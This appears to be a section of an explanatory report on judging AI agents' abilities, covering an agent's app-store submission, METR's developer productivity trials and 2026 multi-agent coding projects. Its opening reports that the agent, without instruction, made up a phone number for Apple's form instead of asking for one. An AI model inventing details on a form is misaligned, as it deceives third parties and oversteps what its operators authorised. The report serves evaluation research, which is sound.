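The logs recorded two actions that the agent took without instruction and that were not visible in the result alone. It made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. While waiting for Apple, it also noticed how much its constant checking cost and reorganised the work, cutting the cost from $35 an hour to $3. The whole run cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app accounted for $25.

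Apple's approval is also a weaker check than it seems. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store screenshots have visible formatting errors.

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only true success rates below about 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because they want early warning of what is possible, not a ranking of models, and one approved app is enough for that purpose. They told Apple about the app four weeks before publishing because spammers could do the same thing thousands of times.

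### Developers who thought they were faster

A randomised trial suggests that working with an agent every day isn't enough to judge its abilities reliably. METR described the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

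The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial is strong evidence against relying on self-reports, because the developers were experts who knew their projects well and were still wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because they used early-2025 tools and knew their code so well that explaining a task could take longer than doing it. METR's time horizon has the opposite bias. Its human workers know nothing about the project beforehand, so a model can look impressive next to them even if it would look slow next to someone with five years' experience of the code.

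METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and then had to change the design. Developers who returned from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error included zero. The estimate was probably too low, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial couldn't measure the benefit on those tasks. The 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, but the lesson about self-reports doesn't depend on which tools were used.

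### Crediting the model, the scaffolding and the people

The large software projects of 2026 look like the opposite of that trial. Kapoor and colleagues summarise three of them:

| Project | Time | People's role | Cost | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | 2 weeks | monitoring | about $20,000 | compiled the Linux kernel | past about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug broke other features |
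| Cursor's web browser | 1 week | setup | $10,000–50,000 | displayed real websites | far from ready for public use |
| Cloudflare's vinext, a rewrite of the web framework Next.js | about 1 week | collaboration | about $1,100 | covered 94% of Next.js's functions | copied an existing, well-specified product |

A compiler turns program code into instructions that a computer can run, and writing one that can handle Linux would take a skilled engineer months. None of the chess programs or image generators in earlier sections did anything comparable. But people also contributed to this compiler, and saying "AI wrote a compiler" leaves out their work.

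People chose the goal, and it came with a ready-made way to check the work. Nicholas Carlini, who ran the compiler project, also solved its worst organisational problem. Sixteen copies of Claude were working in parallel, and when they reached the Linux kernel they all got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. The agents wrote the code, but Carlini noticed that the project had stalled, worked out why, and had an existing compiler, GCC, handle most of the kernel's files so that each agent could look for errors in a different part.

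Similarly, the output of Cursor's swarm of equal agents fell to that of two or three agents. Cursor raised it by putting some agents in charge of others, without making the models more capable.

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the credit belongs to the model, but there may be no such number. Suppose an older and a newer model each attempt a project with basic and elaborate scaffolding, meaning the software and instructions that organise the model's work. These success rates are invented:

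| | Basic scaffolding | Elaborate scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 10% |
| Newer model | 20% | 70% |

Upgrading the model first adds 15 points, and improving the scaffolding then adds 50. In the reverse order, the scaffolding adds 5 points and the model adds 60. Both orders end at 70%. The two changes raise the score far more together than the sum of what each adds alone, so the credit each one gets depends on which is counted first.

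An evaluator can ask whether the help would carry over to the next project. A memory file, or a rule that some agents supervise others, works for almost any job, so an evaluator can reasonably count it as part of the system. Carlini's use of GCC helps only when someone is writing a compiler and a good one already exists. It came from a person's understanding of that particular problem, and a system that needs such help for every new project lacks part of what general agency requires.

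By this standard, the agent deserves credit for most of the work in the app test, although people first spent about eight hours on setup and ran two rehearsals. For the compiler, the agents deserve credit for the programming and some of the planning. Human staff also receive goals, tests and advice from their managers, and they still have agency. But an employer expects an experienced engineer to notice unprompted that sixteen people are fixing the same bug. Evaluators could test for this directly by leaving such a problem in place without telling the agents and recording how long they take to notice it.
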